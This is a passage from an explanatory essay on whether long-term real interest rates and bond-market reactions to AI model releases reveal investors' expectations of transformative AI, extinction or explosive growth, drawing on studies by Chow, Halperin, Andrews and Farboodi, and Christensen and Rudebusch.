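where ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how much people prefer steady consumption to a mix of lean and rich years. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

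In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Their paper supports the link between real rates and growth with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. They prefer bonds to shares because extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth might raise or lower share prices.

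A rough calculation shows how much we can infer from a bond yield about what investors expect from AI. A dollar due in 30 years is worth almost nothing to its owner if AI has by then killed everyone or made everyone immensely rich. If investors put the chance of either outcome at *q*, a bond with a single payment in 30 years loses a fraction *q* of its price, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − *q*)/30. A 10% chance adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yield, a 50% chance 2.3, and a 90% chance 7.7.

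In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. On the rough calculation, if the rate would have been 2.5% without AI, investors see a 7% chance of transformation within 30 years. If it would have been 2%, they see a 20% chance. Economists can't estimate the rate without AI to within half a point, so they can't use the bond market to tell a 7% chance from a 20% chance. The market is still good evidence that most investors don't regard transformative AI as nearly certain, which is roughly Halperin's reading.

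Some critics doubt that rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brought new goods, such as treatments that add years of healthy life, people might save more to afford them. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?* contrasts the effect of optimism with that of people's worries about their jobs and their children's prospects. Worried people tend to save, which lowers rates.

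AI can also raise interest rates without any investor expecting a transformation. Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and Halperin thinks this is probably raising rates already. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term bond markets may at last be adjusting to these spending plans. Some of the increase may therefore reflect demand for loans rather than expectations of explosive growth or extinction.

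In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) later tested how bonds react to AI news by comparing yields 15 trading days before and after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. The theory predicts that yields will rise if a release makes transformative AI seem closer. Long-term US government yields instead fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. A change that large occurred around randomly chosen dates only 2% to 3% of the time, but the result was not significant with five-day windows.

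The July 2026 version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates up to December 2025 and finds average falls of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved earlier. In a simple model, the average fall would mean that investors lowered either their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.098 points, or their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.049 points. The first figure is hard to believe if taken literally, because 30 such releases would have cut the estimated yearly chance by almost three points. Unless that estimate rose again between releases, it must have started at 3% or more.

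Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations that don't require pessimism about growth. AI's profits may go to wealthy households that save much of their income, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Bond prices can't show which explanation is right, and in Andrews and Farboodi's model, they can't distinguish extinction from abundance either.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances pass, in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But when they added up the changes in the three-day windows around AI releases, all four of their estimates had fallen, by 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about AI therefore doesn't appear to explain the rise, and they call it a puzzle. However,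 they followed Andrews and Farboodi in using model releases as their AI news, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

Interest rates can't help with the invented contract, because a disaster that killed 100,000 people would barely change how much everyone else saves. They would be more relevant to a contract on human extinction within ten years. But even then, going from a 3% to a 12% chance would change the ten-year real rate by only about one percentage point, as much as the natural rate has risen since 2020 for reasons economists can't yet explain.
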